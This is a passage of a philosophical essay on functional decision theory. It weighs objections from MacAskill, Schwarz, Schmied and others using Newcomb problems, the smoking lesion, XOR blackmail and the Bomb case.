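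Here the degree of dependence is the share of the group that would have changed with her, which is a tenth. It is less clear what a degree of dependence between two people would be. It might be the probability that one sister would have chosen differently if the other had, but for an FDT agent that is a probability about an impossible situation. Small differences in this probability can also change the advice. The threshold in the prisoner's dilemma is still 0.001, so she may have to distinguish a probability of 0.001 from one of 0.0005.

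Demski describes how a machine might come to believe in such dependence. A robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself will see the simulation's moves change with its own. It may find it easier to infer that it controls the simulation than to discover that the two are running on separate computers. Against a near-copy, it would presumably find a weaker connection. But the strength of the connection also depends on how the robot varies its moves. If it changes its move by reasoning, the simulation does the same. If it tosses a coin that the simulation doesn't have, the connection disappears, and a scientist testing what the robot controls would use the coin. Demski admits that a structure learned in this way would be something of an accident. A defender who appeals to degrees can still use the word "control", but she can't say how much control an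 agent has until she explains which of these two tests counts.

Demski's more modest position, that the graph of dependence belongs to the agent's own model, avoids this problem because the agent can use whatever number she believes. But that number can still be a bad one. Suppose two sisters are near-copies, and one thinks the dependence is 0.5 while the other thinks it is zero. The first cooperates, expecting at least an even chance that her sister will too, and gets nothing because her sister defects. This outcome is evidence against her model, but it can't be evidence against what the model implies would have happened if she had defected, and the claim of control needs that too. At most, her model justifies acting as though she controlled her sister.

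The safest course is to claim control only over exact copies. The proposal for pragmatic FDT treats exact copies as an easy case that barely needs checking. The commenter on *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* uses the name "Self-FDT" for a version that reliably cooperates only with agents whose source code is identical to its own. The commenter would prefer a method that could tell whether two agents are similar enough for a single decision, but nobody has one. Under such a method, two sisters might count as similar enough when they vote but not when they decide about children.

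Unlike many programs, people don't have exact copies, so a person who followed Self-FDT would control only her own choices. She would avoid the miserable life in Procreation, but as a pilot she would divert on every flight. She would also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor had an exact copy of her.

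## Predictors who go by a gene or a nationality

Real predictors don't have exact copies of the people they predict, and many don't have even a rough model of them. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Another relies on the agent's past behaviour. A third has painted the transparent box green, knowing that green is the agent's favourite colour and that she will struggle to leave it behind. None of these predictors runs anything like the agent's algorithm. A predictor only has to beat chance to create a Newcomb problem, so MacAskill thinks the vast majority of possible Newcomb problems are of this kind.

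When a predictor goes by a gene or a nationality, FDT seems to treat the forecast as a mere correlation and so to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill replies that the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor works, and that FDT has therefore lost much of its original appeal.

The nationality example is weaker than it looks. If the agent knows that she is Scottish and that the predictor fills box B for every Scot, she knows that the box is full. Her choice gives her no more evidence about it, so even an evidential decision theorist takes both boxes and collects $1,001,000. The example separates the two theories only if she doesn't know her nationality or doesn't know the predictor's method. If she doesn't know the method, she has to allow that the predictor may have modeled her reasoning, and a probability of about 1 in 1,000 that it did is enough to make an FDT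 agent take one box.

Demski accepts that FDT will sometimes recommend taking two boxes where EDT recommends one. In his comments on MacAskill's essay, he distinguishes evidential from functional Newcomb problems, and thinks Yudkowsky and Soares would want to take one box in the functional ones only. But he adds that there may be some real dependence in the nationality case. In his example, a tenth of Scots read the same fairy tale as the agent, and if she had chosen differently, they might have too. He suspects that a tenth is too few to change the forecast.

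Even a small chance of affecting the forecast could be reason enough to take one box, given the stakes. Suppose a Scot doesn't know how most Scots choose, and the predictor goes by the majority. If 45% of Scots would take one box whatever she did, and 45% would take two, the remaining tenth decides the forecast. If the split is 20% to 70%, the tenth makes no difference. She should take one box if she thinks the chance that this tenth is decisive is above 0.001. This relies on the claim that the tenth would have chosen differently if she had.

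### From a lesion to a predictor

MacAskill also argues that there is no sharp line between a statistical regularity and a prediction. In his first case, a physical process S, such as a lesion, inclines people to take one box and also causes there to be money in box B. Nobody is predicting anything, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. In his second case, S affects the box only through a second agent, who looks at S, sees that it will make the first agent take one box, and puts the million in box B. MacAskill expects functional decision theorists to recommend taking one box in this case, and he asks why it should matter that S has its effect through another agent's mind. The second agent might not understand what she is doing, or might understand it only partly, and FDT's recommendation has to change at some level of sophistication.

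In another series, S becomes more complex and agent-like until it is a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change in S changes what FDT recommends, which MacAskill finds very implausible.

Demski answers that every theory of this kind has sharp changes in what it recommends. If one act is worth 1 and another 0.999, expected utility theory recommends the first, and a very small change can reverse that. Small changes in causal structure can also change CDT's advice. Suppose that leaving box A behind releases a switch wired to a machine that fills box B. CDT recommends taking one box if the wire is intact, but both if the wire has a one-millimetre gap. Nobody holds this against CDT, because the gap makes a million-dollar difference to what the agent's act achieves.

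The agent's valuations needn't jump either. Let d be her probability that the forecast would have matched her function's output, whichever output that was. Taking one box is then better by d × 1,000,000 − 1,000. If d rises gradually along MacAskill's series, so does this difference, and the two options are worth the same at the point where the advice changes.

So the objection must be that nothing important changes where FDT draws its line. Yudkowsky and Soares invite this objection by contrasting a predictor with a cancer that does not evaluate anyone's future decisions, as if the evaluator made the difference. A case in Schwarz's *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* suggests that it doesn't. An agent has just swallowed a pill that stops her from forming memories for a few minutes. She faces a transparent box holding $10 and an opaque box holding $1,000 or nothing, and whatever she takes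 goes to her favourite charity. The experimenter tells her that she faced the same choice yesterday, after taking the same pill, and that the opaque box is full today if and only if she took just the opaque box yesterday.

In this case, a clerk who doesn't understand the agent at all could fill the box from a record of what she chose yesterday. Yet an FDT agent should take one box, because yesterday she computed the same function on nearly the same input. A brilliant psychologist who looked only at her passport would give her no such reason. FDT's recommendation therefore depends on whether the contents of the box would have been different if her function had returned something else. The predictor's sophistication doesn't matter in itself. In MacAskill's first series, an intermediary who merely checks for the lesion changes nothing, so FDT should still recommend two boxes. But if S is a full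 record of how the agent reasons, and something works out from it what she will conclude, FDT should recommend one box, even if that something is a machine that doesn't understand what it is doing.

This makes the line less arbitrary, but a critic will ask how to tell which side a case is on. The proposal for pragmatic FDT recommends randomised trials. An experimenter could persuade a random half of a group, before the forecast, to take one box. If the forecasts for that half change, the predictor is tracking how people decide. If the predictor is reading a gene, the forecasts won't change, just as persuading people to give up smoking wouldn't remove their lesions. This extends Yudkowsky's point that a causal decision theorist would pay to commit herself to taking one box but not to avoiding gum.

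The trial is a good test for predictors who study people, but it measures what causes a forecast, so it can't be applied to a twin at the far end of the universe, whom no experimenter can reach. The result may also depend on how many people the experimenter persuades. Persuading one Scot wouldn't change a forecast based on nationality, but persuading all of them might well change the next one. The agent still has to decide who would have changed with her, which is the problem of how similar two agents must be.

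Pragmatic FDT, which uses only matches that an agent can find and exploit, embraces the changes in advice that MacAskill finds embarrassing. Its advice changes at least twice along a range of predictors:

- If the predictor goes by a fixed nationality, the agent finds no match and takes both boxes. Scots who work this out do best of all, because the predictor expects them to take one box.
- If the predictor is a shrewd person with good instincts, there is some connection between her reasoning and the forecast, but usually too little, so she takes both boxes.
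- If the predictor simulates her, she takes one box.
- If she can also tell whether she is in the simulation, her best rule is to take one box there and both boxes in reality.

The last change is easy to explain, because the simulation has a different input from the real agent and her function can return different outputs for the two. A careful predictor would make the inputs the same. The advice about the shrewd person is harder to accept. With a million dollars against a thousand, the agent should take both boxes only if she is about 99.9% sure that the forecast doesn't depend on her reasoning, and few people could be that sure when the predictor is a good judge of character. The advice should change along the range, as in the proposal, but with these prizes it should change earlier.

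### Why FDT can't count every correlation

A functional decision theorist could avoid having to decide which correlations count by counting all of them, as EDT does. Yudkowsky and Soares use three cases to show the drawbacks of this approach.

In their formal version of the smoking lesion problem, the lesion makes smoking worth $1,000 to the agent, while people without it would pay $1 to avoid smoking. The agent can't tell which preference she has. EDT values abstaining at $990,000 and smoking at $11,000, the same values it gives one-boxing and two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. An FDT agent who has the lesion assigns the same probability, p, to having it whether she smokes or abstains. People without the lesion have different preferences, so they run the decision procedure on different inputs and abstain whatever she decides.

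- Smoke: p × 11,000 + (1 − p) × 990,000
- Abstain: p × 10,000 + (1 − p) × 990,000

Smoking is ahead by p × $1,000.

In the cosmic ray problem, an EDT agent who expects to take the $1 takes it, because taking the $100 would mean that a ray had struck her and she needed the $1,000 check-up. If she expects to take the $100, EDT values the $1 at −$999, so she takes the $100. Under EDT, then, a bad expectation can be self-fulfilling. An FDT agent takes the $100 whichever she expects, which disproves any claim that only a ray could make her do it.

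The remaining case, *XOR blackmail*, comes from Soares and Fallenstein. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if either she has no termites and will pay on getting the letter, or she has termites and won't pay. The letter explains all this.

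| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| Pays if she gets the letter | no letter, loses $1,000,000 | letter, loses $1,000 |
| Refuses if she gets the letter | letter, loses $1,000,000 | no letter, loses nothing |

Once she has the letter, paying would prove that her house is sound, and refusing would prove that it isn't. An EDT agent compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000, and pays. But paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. If t is the chance that she has them, a policy of refusing saves her (1 − t) × $1,000 on average. A causal decision theorist refuses because the termites were there or not before she chose, and a functional decision theorist refuses because the letter depends on her decision function but the termites don't.

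### Noticing the tickle

Evidentialists often answer the smoking lesion with the *tickle defence*, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge to smoke. An agent can feel whether she has this urge, and once she knows, smoking gives her no further evidence about whether she has the lesion. EDT therefore lets her smoke.

The defence assumes that the lesion works through desire and that the agent knows her own desires. Schwarz discusses challenges to both assumptions in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*. Bas van Fraassen suggested that the lesion might affect whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies that the agent's real option is then to *try* to smoke, and trying is no evidence of the lesion. Schwarz agrees, but he sees no reason why a rational agent must know her desires. To maximise expected utility,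 she has to choose according to her desires, and she could do that without being able to report them.

Ahmed suggests that the agent would learn about her desires by deliberating, because she becomes confident that she will smoke as she decides to do it. Schwarz replies that she would learn about them too late. While she is undecided, smoking is still bad news, and once she is certain that she will smoke, EDT can't assign a value to abstaining.

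Another of Ahmed's arguments doesn't require the agent to know all her desires. Suppose she knows that smoking is the worse news, and that if she abstains, it will be for that reason. By abstaining she then learns only that she acts on such news, and nothing about the lesion, so smoking wasn't worse news after all. Schwarz replies with a version in which a gene produces so strong a desire to smoke that its carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. The agent doesn't have the gene but doesn't know this. Every carrier smokes, so by abstaining she would learn that she isn't one, and EDT recommends abstaining. She can't tell whether smoking is bad news by her own preferences, because she doesn't know them. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that this case is coherent, but it shows how much a critic has to stipulate to keep the lesion case as an objection to EDT.

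Eells also developed a fuller account of ideal deliberation to support his defence. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* argues that even if such deliberation always removed the misleading evidence, it would not always settle on the right act, since some Newcomb-like problems have no dominant option. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Eells's defence can make an EDT agent take both boxes in Newcomb's problem as well, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to take one box.

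The simple version may avoid this. An agent who knows her desires can tell whether she has the lesion, but not what a good predictor forecast, because the forecast also depends on how she will reason from those desires. She can therefore smoke and still take one box, so evidentialists can reach much the same verdicts as FDT without making any claim about functions.

Ahmed concludes that hardly any realistic case has the structure that critics of EDT need. The only realistic Newcomb problems he accepts are prisoner's dilemmas, where EDT recommends cooperating, which isn't obviously wrong. The philosopher Huw Price goes further. He thinks anyone who believes that the money in the box depends evidentially on her choice must also believe that it depends causally on it, so we can't clearly understand a case that stipulates only the evidential dependence. Schwarz disagrees with both. He thinks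 the memory pill could create a real Newcomb problem, and that a single coherent case where EDT gives clearly bad advice would refute it, however unlikely the case.

Yudkowsky and Soares largely concede the smoking lesion to defenders of EDT. They point out that if everyone in the population followed EDT, nobody would smoke and there would be no correlation. The problem arises only if the agent lives among people who decide differently from her and doesn't know it. They rely instead on XOR blackmail, where noticing a tickle doesn't help because an EDT agent pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly.

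But *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* suggests in a footnote that XOR blackmail counts more against updating on what one has observed than against evidential reasoning as such. An agent who evaluates her policy before the letter arrives can reason evidentially and still refuse. At that point, learning that she is a refuser would give her no evidence about termites, only about when she would get a letter, and she would expect to save (1 − t) × $1,000 by refusing. The footnote seems right, so there is less for FDT to explain.

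### A gene nobody can feel

In *Two-boxing, smoking and chewing gum in Medical Newcomb problems*, Caspar Oesterheld devised a case that is harder to explain away than the lesion or the nationality. In this case, a study has found that most people who take both boxes carry a certain gene, and that people who take one box don't. The predictor reads the agent's DNA and puts the million in box B if the gene is absent. The agent doesn't know whether she has the gene, and it needn't produce any feeling she could notice.

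Oesterheld expected most readers of LessWrong to take one box, though he thought Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory implies taking both. He also observed that this predictor does little more than give out money according to people's genes. Without the predictor, the problem has the same structure as Yudkowsky's chewing gum case, with a missing million in place of a throat abscess. Anyone who takes one box but chews the gum has to explain how the two cases differ.

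Bentham's Bulldog uses a gene of this kind to pose a dilemma for FDT. FDT's defenders could define dependence by what the agent would expect if she learned her algorithm's output. If she learned that it was "one box", she would think that she probably lacked the gene and that the box was probably full, so she should take one box. But the gene isn't supposed to affect what FDT recommends, and this definition turns FDT into an updateless form of EDT, which evaluates options from the agent's prior. If FDT's defenders reject this definition, he says, they have no other and can't derive any advice from the theory.

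The first commenter on Oesterheld's post suggested asking how the predictor came to use this gene, which may be the best alternative. If the predictor picked a gene at random that happened to go with taking both boxes, the choices of people like the agent don't affect how many people get the million, so she may as well take the extra $1,000. If the predictor instead searched for the most common gene among those who take both boxes, the choices of everyone who reasons as she does help to determine which gene that is, and so who gets the million. The gene that causes abscesses wasn't selected because it goes with chewing gum, so she can chew the gum.

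This distinction is principled and doesn't reduce to the strength of a correlation. It fits FDT well, since a search through people's choices depends on the functions that produce those choices. But it doesn't define dependence, because someone who says the search would have found a different gene is already relying on a view about what would have followed from a different output.

Bentham's Bulldog is too quick to treat the lack of a definition as fatal, though. Causal dependence also differs from what one would expect on learning that something happened, and CDT's followers use it all the time. Demski recalls Yudkowsky's point that CDT also takes the causal structure of a problem as given, so both theories leave part of the account to be supplied later. Demski concedes that causal structure may seem much easier to learn. Experiments can reveal it, but functional decision theorists can use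 those experiments only where a difference in people's reasoning would have caused a difference in the forecast.

Other defenders could accept the collapse. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that some of their allies hope for an evidential version of FDT, and *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* describes FDT as originally neutral between evidential and causal ways of evaluating options. Accepting the collapse would change the advice very little.

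| | EDT | Updateless EDT, conditioning on the output | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion, desires unknown | abstain | abstain | smoke |
| Cosmic ray | $1 or $100 | $100 | $100 |
| XOR blackmail | pay | refuse | refuse |
| Gene predictor, gene picked at random | one box | one box | both boxes |

Updateless EDT takes the $100 in the cosmic ray problem because a ray changes what the agent does without changing what her function returns. If she learned that her function returned "$100", she would have no reason to expect a trip to the hospital. However, she must give that output nonzero probability, or she can't condition on it.

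The two theories disagree only about the lesion and the gene, where something influences the agent's reasoning without her noticing. Even there, the evidence may be weak. Another commenter on Oesterheld's post pointed out that if the people in the study were bad at decision theory, or hadn't heard of the results, we can infer little from their choices about someone who has thought the problem through. *Did EDT get it right all along?* accepts that an agent who notices a tickle has nothing more to learn from her act, but recommends using the evidence until she notices one. On that view, FDT is wrong in these cases, and the agent should abstain and take one box.

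A defender who accepts the collapse keeps nearly all of FDT's advice but loses the argument for control. An updateless evidentialist takes one box because of what she would expect on learning her function's output. She needn't believe that she controls that output or anything correlated with it. To show that control affects what an agent should do, a functional decision theorist has to rely on cases like the lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares advise philosophers to abandon.

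## Choosing when the result is already in view

Updateless evidentialists and FDT agents also agree about the cases that critics find hardest to accept, in which the agent can already see what a prediction about her choice led to. An FDT agent treats what she sees as an input to her decision function and doesn't hold it fixed, so in these cases one of her hypotheticals contradicts what she sees.

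### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's case Bomb, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, tests this feature of FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty, and taking it costs her $100. Left is free but contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of her to predict which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and put nothing in Left if the simulation took Left. Such predictions fail once in a trillion trillion times. A note explains that the predictor expected her to take Right. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her again.

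FDT recommends Left because if her function returned "Left", the simulation would have taken Left too, there would be no bomb, and she would save $100. CDT and EDT both recommend Right. MacAskill considers FDT's advice much worse than the worst advice of either rival. It also violates his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each option would bring her should choose the option with the highest utility. He expects some readers to object that nobody is completely certain, and answers that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

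Schwarz makes a parallel remark about blackmail in *On Functional Decision Theory*. An agent can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the agent will never be in such a situation again. Under FDT, the agent should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom receive threats. Schwarz asks how that is relevant to someone who has already been threatened: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

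He also finds it odd how FDT reaches this advice, since one normally evaluates an act by imagining performing it. An FDT agent evaluates refusing mostly by imagining that no threat arrives, and so that she refuses nothing. She evaluates taking the box with the bomb almost entirely by imagining that there is no bomb. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, she at least imagines herself doing what her function returns, but in Bomb, the output she imagines is an instruction for a situation that would then almost certainly never arise. If she controls anything by choosing that output, she controls whether she gets into this situation, not what happens to her in it.

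### The sum from the prior

MacAskill doesn't specify whether the simulation sees a bomb. Suppose it does, so that the predictor is forecasting what the agent would do on seeing one, and let V be the value in dollars that she places on her life. Before she sees the boxes, her two possible policies for that situation have these average costs:

- Take Left: V × 10⁻²⁴
- Take Right: 100 × (1 − 10⁻²⁴), which is almost exactly 100

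(If her policy is to take Right and the predictor errs, Left is empty and she can take it for free.) Left is therefore the better policy unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶. If she values it at $10 million, a policy of taking Left has an expected cost of 10⁻¹⁷ dollars.

One commenter on MacAskill's essay suspects these extreme numbers bias us against FDT. Most people wouldn't press a button that gave them $100 and had a one in 10²⁴ chance of burning them to death. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less reliable. If it errs 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average, and a policy of taking Right costs $99. FDT's advice is less shocking in this version, but an agent who can see the fine waiting in Left still loses $900 more by taking it.

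Critics of FDT accept calculations like these but deny that they are relevant to what the agent should do. Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average than selfish CDT agents. He prefers to judge a theory by how well its followers do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they came to face them. CDT generally does better on that test, since an agent who already sees a bomb in front of her survives if she follows CDT.

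Demski defends the other test in his comments on MacAskill's essay. He thinks anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind some procedure that puts agents into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they can expect to do under that procedure. On his view, an agent who complains about the bomb is like a gambler who complains about losing at excellent odds. Another commenter compares the agent to a passenger who wasn't foolish to board a plane that then crashed.

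But the gambler has already placed her bet and the passenger is in the air, whereas the agent hasn't yet taken a box. A gambler who could withdraw her stake after seeing a losing roll would do so. The comparison works only if the agent placed her bet when the predictor ran her function and is placing that same bet by deciding now. A functional decision theorist believes this, but the comparison gives nobody else a reason to believe it.

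An agent who judges policies by her prior can still use what she has learned. MacAskill objects that someone who used to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since found that she prefers hummus, should obviously choose hummus. Demski agrees that she should. A policy can prescribe different acts depending on what she learns, and by her prior "take whichever I turn out to like" is better than "take avocado regardless". Judging by the prior gives a different answer from judging by updated beliefs only when what she would do in one situation affects how she fares in another, usually because somebody predicts what she would do.

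Demski adds that this reasoning needs no unusual counterfactuals. If Bomb is drawn as a single-player game, the strategy that is best from the start takes Left. CDT's advice corresponds to the stricter requirement that the strategy also be best from every later point. This supports the calculation but weakens its connection with control. An agent who picks a strategy at the start of a game has ordinary control over what follows, because she picks it before anyone predicts her.

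Another objection is that FDT's advice can depend on how the bomb got there. Demski accepts that FDT would treat the problem as radically different if it mentioned only the bomb and the $100, and no predictor. Two agents could therefore face identical bombs, with identical consequences, and FDT would advise one to take Left and the other to take Right.

The bomb is also evidence about the agent. Suppose she was 99.9% sure beforehand that she would take Left on seeing a bomb. A bomb is almost certain to appear if she would take Right, but has only a 10⁻²⁴ chance of appearing if she would take Left. Once she sees it, her probability that she will take Left should fall to about 10⁻²¹. If Hieronymi is right that someone can be certain what she will decide and still have to decide it, this doesn't take away her control. But to follow FDT, she has to take Left, which she is practically certain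 she won't do.

### Perhaps she is the simulation

Some defenders of FDT answer that the agent can't be sure she is the real person. If she is the predictor's simulation, no bomb will hurt her, and by taking Left she causes the predictor to leave that box empty for someone else. That would be ordinary causal control, so even a causal decision theorist might take Left.

Wei Dai, whose 2009 proposal led to UDT, examines this reply in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. If the simulation sees an empty box, it takes Left. An agent who sees a bomb then knows that she is real and that the predictor has made a mistake, and UDT agrees that she should take Right. If the simulation sees a bomb, she can't tell whether she is real or simulated. But suppose she is selfish, caring only about whoever is having *this* experience. If she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference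 to her, because the simulation ends once she chooses. If she is real, Left will kill her. So she should take Right.

Dai explains that UDT can't give that answer because it evaluates whole histories of the world, and these don't specify which person in them is "me". In effect, the theory makes an agent care about her copies. He thinks this may be acceptable in an AI but is a problem for humans, who plausibly have such selfish values. Another commenter replied that a selfish person would still want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. Dai agreed, but didn't know what to say to someone who hadn't bound herself and now preferred Right.

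The reply is doubtful even for an unselfish agent. If she expects to take Right, the simulation and the real agent both see a bomb, so she might reasonably give herself an even chance of being either. Taking Left would save the real agent $100 if she is the simulation and kill her if she is real, so a causal decision theorist takes Right. If she instead expects to take Left, the real agent will almost never see a bomb, so an agent who sees one is almost certainly the simulation, and Left looks safe. Defenders who tell her that she is almost certainly a simulation are therefore assuming that she will take Left. She could ask which expectation would be better to have from the start, but that repeats Demski's reply.

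A reader made a similar point to Schwarz about blackmail, arguing that the agent's decision whether to pay determines whether she is real or merely hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. Bentham's Bulldog stipulates in *Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that the simulation isn't conscious, so that a conscious agent knows she isn't in it. One commenter objected that if she can tell the difference, and it affects what she does, the simulation will predict her badly.

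But a predictor needn't simulate anyone. In *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, Elias Schmied considers a blackmailer who threatens to publish an agent's embarrassing secret unless she pays $100. He makes the threat only if he predicts that she will pay. FDT is supposed to cover such cases even if the predictions are right only 60% of the time. A policy of paying then costs her $60 on average. If publication would cost her $120, a policy of refusing costs 0.4 × 120 = $48 on average, so FDT recommends refusing, provided that the predictions depend on her decision function. Yet once she has received the threat, refusing costs $20 more than paying. And since the prediction is only a rough guess about her character, she can hardly suppose that she is a simulation the blackmailer is using to make it.

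### Three pictures of what she is doing

Schmied distinguishes three ways to make sense of FDT's advice when the simulation reply isn't available. He describes all three as metaphysical claims.

On the first view, there are branches of reality other than the one the agent sees. By being someone who takes Left, she benefits her counterparts in branches where the box is empty. If 10²⁴ of them each save $100, they save $10²⁶ in total, the amount at which the policies break even. This preserves a kind of control, but she now burns for the benefit of others, which a selfish agent has no reason to do. Connecting her choice with the predictions in the other branches also still requires subjunctive dependence. One could care about such branches without believing in them, but Schmied doubts that anyone really cares about what they don't, at some level, regard as real.

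The second picture has only one reality. By deciding on Left, the agent makes it the case that she was almost certainly never in front of a bomb. Soares writes that "*all* decision-making power comes from the ability to induce contradictions", and on this view she rules out her present situation much as an ordinary agent rules out the futures she rejects. A commenter on one of Schmied's other posts objects to calling this "changing" the past, because the past was always one way and her decision settles which way that was, just as decisions settle the future in a deterministic world. Schmied replies that the agent must still believe that what she seems to see is, in some sense, almost certainly not real.

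This is the strongest claim of control, since on this view she controls whether she faces the bomb at all. But anyone who takes Left in front of a real bomb burns. A defender will say we should expect this, because an agent who succeeds in ruling out the situation is never in it. That is consistent, but it means that nobody who is really in the situation can exercise that control.

Schmied quotes Soares as agreeing that calling his view flatly wrong about metaphysics would be a valid objection. Soares denies that Guaranteed Payoffs is one, because he doesn't accept that the agent is passing up a guaranteed payoff. If the predictor was right about her, the outcome "there is a bomb and she takes Left" is impossible, so it doesn't belong among her options. To apply the principle, MacAskill has to hold the bomb fixed while he varies her choice. Soares seems right that this is where they disagree.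 Guaranteed Payoffs makes vivid what an agent can lose by following FDT, but it won't persuade someone who rejects MacAskill's way of varying the choice.

On the third picture, the agent may be an abstract computation, as in Garrabrant's "I am an algorithm", and the computation determines what happens in the physical world. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent who sees a full box and thinks of her procedure as "(maybe) implemented by my body". If she doesn't know whether a body is carrying out her reasoning, seeing a bomb doesn't prove it exists. Schmied considers but rejects a version on which she doubts whether her experience is happening at all. To get FDT's answer, she would have to learn nothing from the experience, since even a slight update would favour the safe choice more than FDT allows. A commenter replies that she can be sure of her experience and leave it out when she compares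 policies. This avoids the absurd doubt, but a critic will ask why she should leave it out.

Other commenters think she needs no metaphysics. One suggests that an act can be good because it belongs to the most successful strategy. Schmied asks why refusing would count as successful for an AI that is blackmailed as soon as it is created, since refusing leaves that AI worse off. Another commenter points to poker, where the best strategy sometimes has a player fold at random even though raising would have paid better. But in an equilibrium, a player who chooses at random between folding and raising expects to do equally well with either, whereas the agent who takes Left dies.

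### Good dispositions and bad acts

MacAskill thinks causal decision theorists can capture much of FDT's appeal by using CDT to assess dispositions as well as acts. In a prisoner's dilemma, defecting can be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for example because other people can read someone's character. If the agent in Bomb could choose her disposition before the predictor examined her, she should choose to be disposed to take Left. Once the bomb is in front of her, the right act is still to take Right. On this view, she had causal control over her output earlier, through her character, but she has no causal control over the prediction now.

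The philosopher Kenny Easwaran makes a similar distinction in a comment on Schmied's work. He thinks that CDT correctly identifies the rational act, that FDT correctly identifies the rational decision algorithm, and that Newcomb problems show the rational algorithm doesn't always produce the rational act. Yudkowsky replied that this misunderstands FDT, because the agent determines her algorithm's output rather than choosing among algorithms. Easwaran's proposal therefore reconciles CDT and FDT by giving up the claim that the agent controls that output as she decides.

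Demski resists the separation for another reason. He thinks the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should produce the best acts. Philosophers have long debated something similar under the name "resoluteness", which means sticking to a plan when one's present preferences favour abandoning it. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that it can be rational to act on a beneficial way of deliberating even when that requires choosing against one's preferences. Demski also asks why MacAskill, who lets CDT assess anything, doesn't let it assess "the output of the algorithm given these inputs". CDT would then favour Left, so far as intervening on the output also affects a predictor who runs the same algorithm, though a causal decision theorist will deny that it does.

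Schmied concedes even more to the critics in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026). He suggests treating FDT's advice as being about keeping commitments rather than choosing rationally. On this view, an agent should commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. If she later faces the bomb, she takes Left because of this "great commitment", and can agree with MacAskill that the act itself is irrational.

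Dai objected that this proposal gives up too soon on an account of rationality on which one should always do what is rational. Schmied doesn't regard the proposal as the final truth either. It is the first step in his series *Decision theory and metaphysics*, where he later argues that the metaphysical claims FDT needs are true.

Yudkowsky's more technical objection is that a causal decision theorist who makes the great commitment becomes what writers on LessWrong call "Son-of-CDT", not an FDT agent. She has a causal reason to commit only where her commitment can affect the prediction. Schmied answers that hardly anyone needs to worry about this, since nobody has predicted human beings closely enough before they made the commitment. That may be true in ordinary life, but in Bomb the predictor is superb and died long ago. If the predictor ran the simulation before the agent committed and didn't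 foresee that she would, her commitment could not have kept the bomb out of the box, but under FDT she should still take Left.

On this account, the agent controls her output by binding herself before anyone predicts it. But even if she commits in time, she may not be able to keep her word. One of Schmied's readers would pay a few hundred dollars to honour a past self's commitment, but wouldn't burn to death for it. If the commitment still leaves the agent free to take Right when she sees the bomb, she has a strong causal reason to break it.
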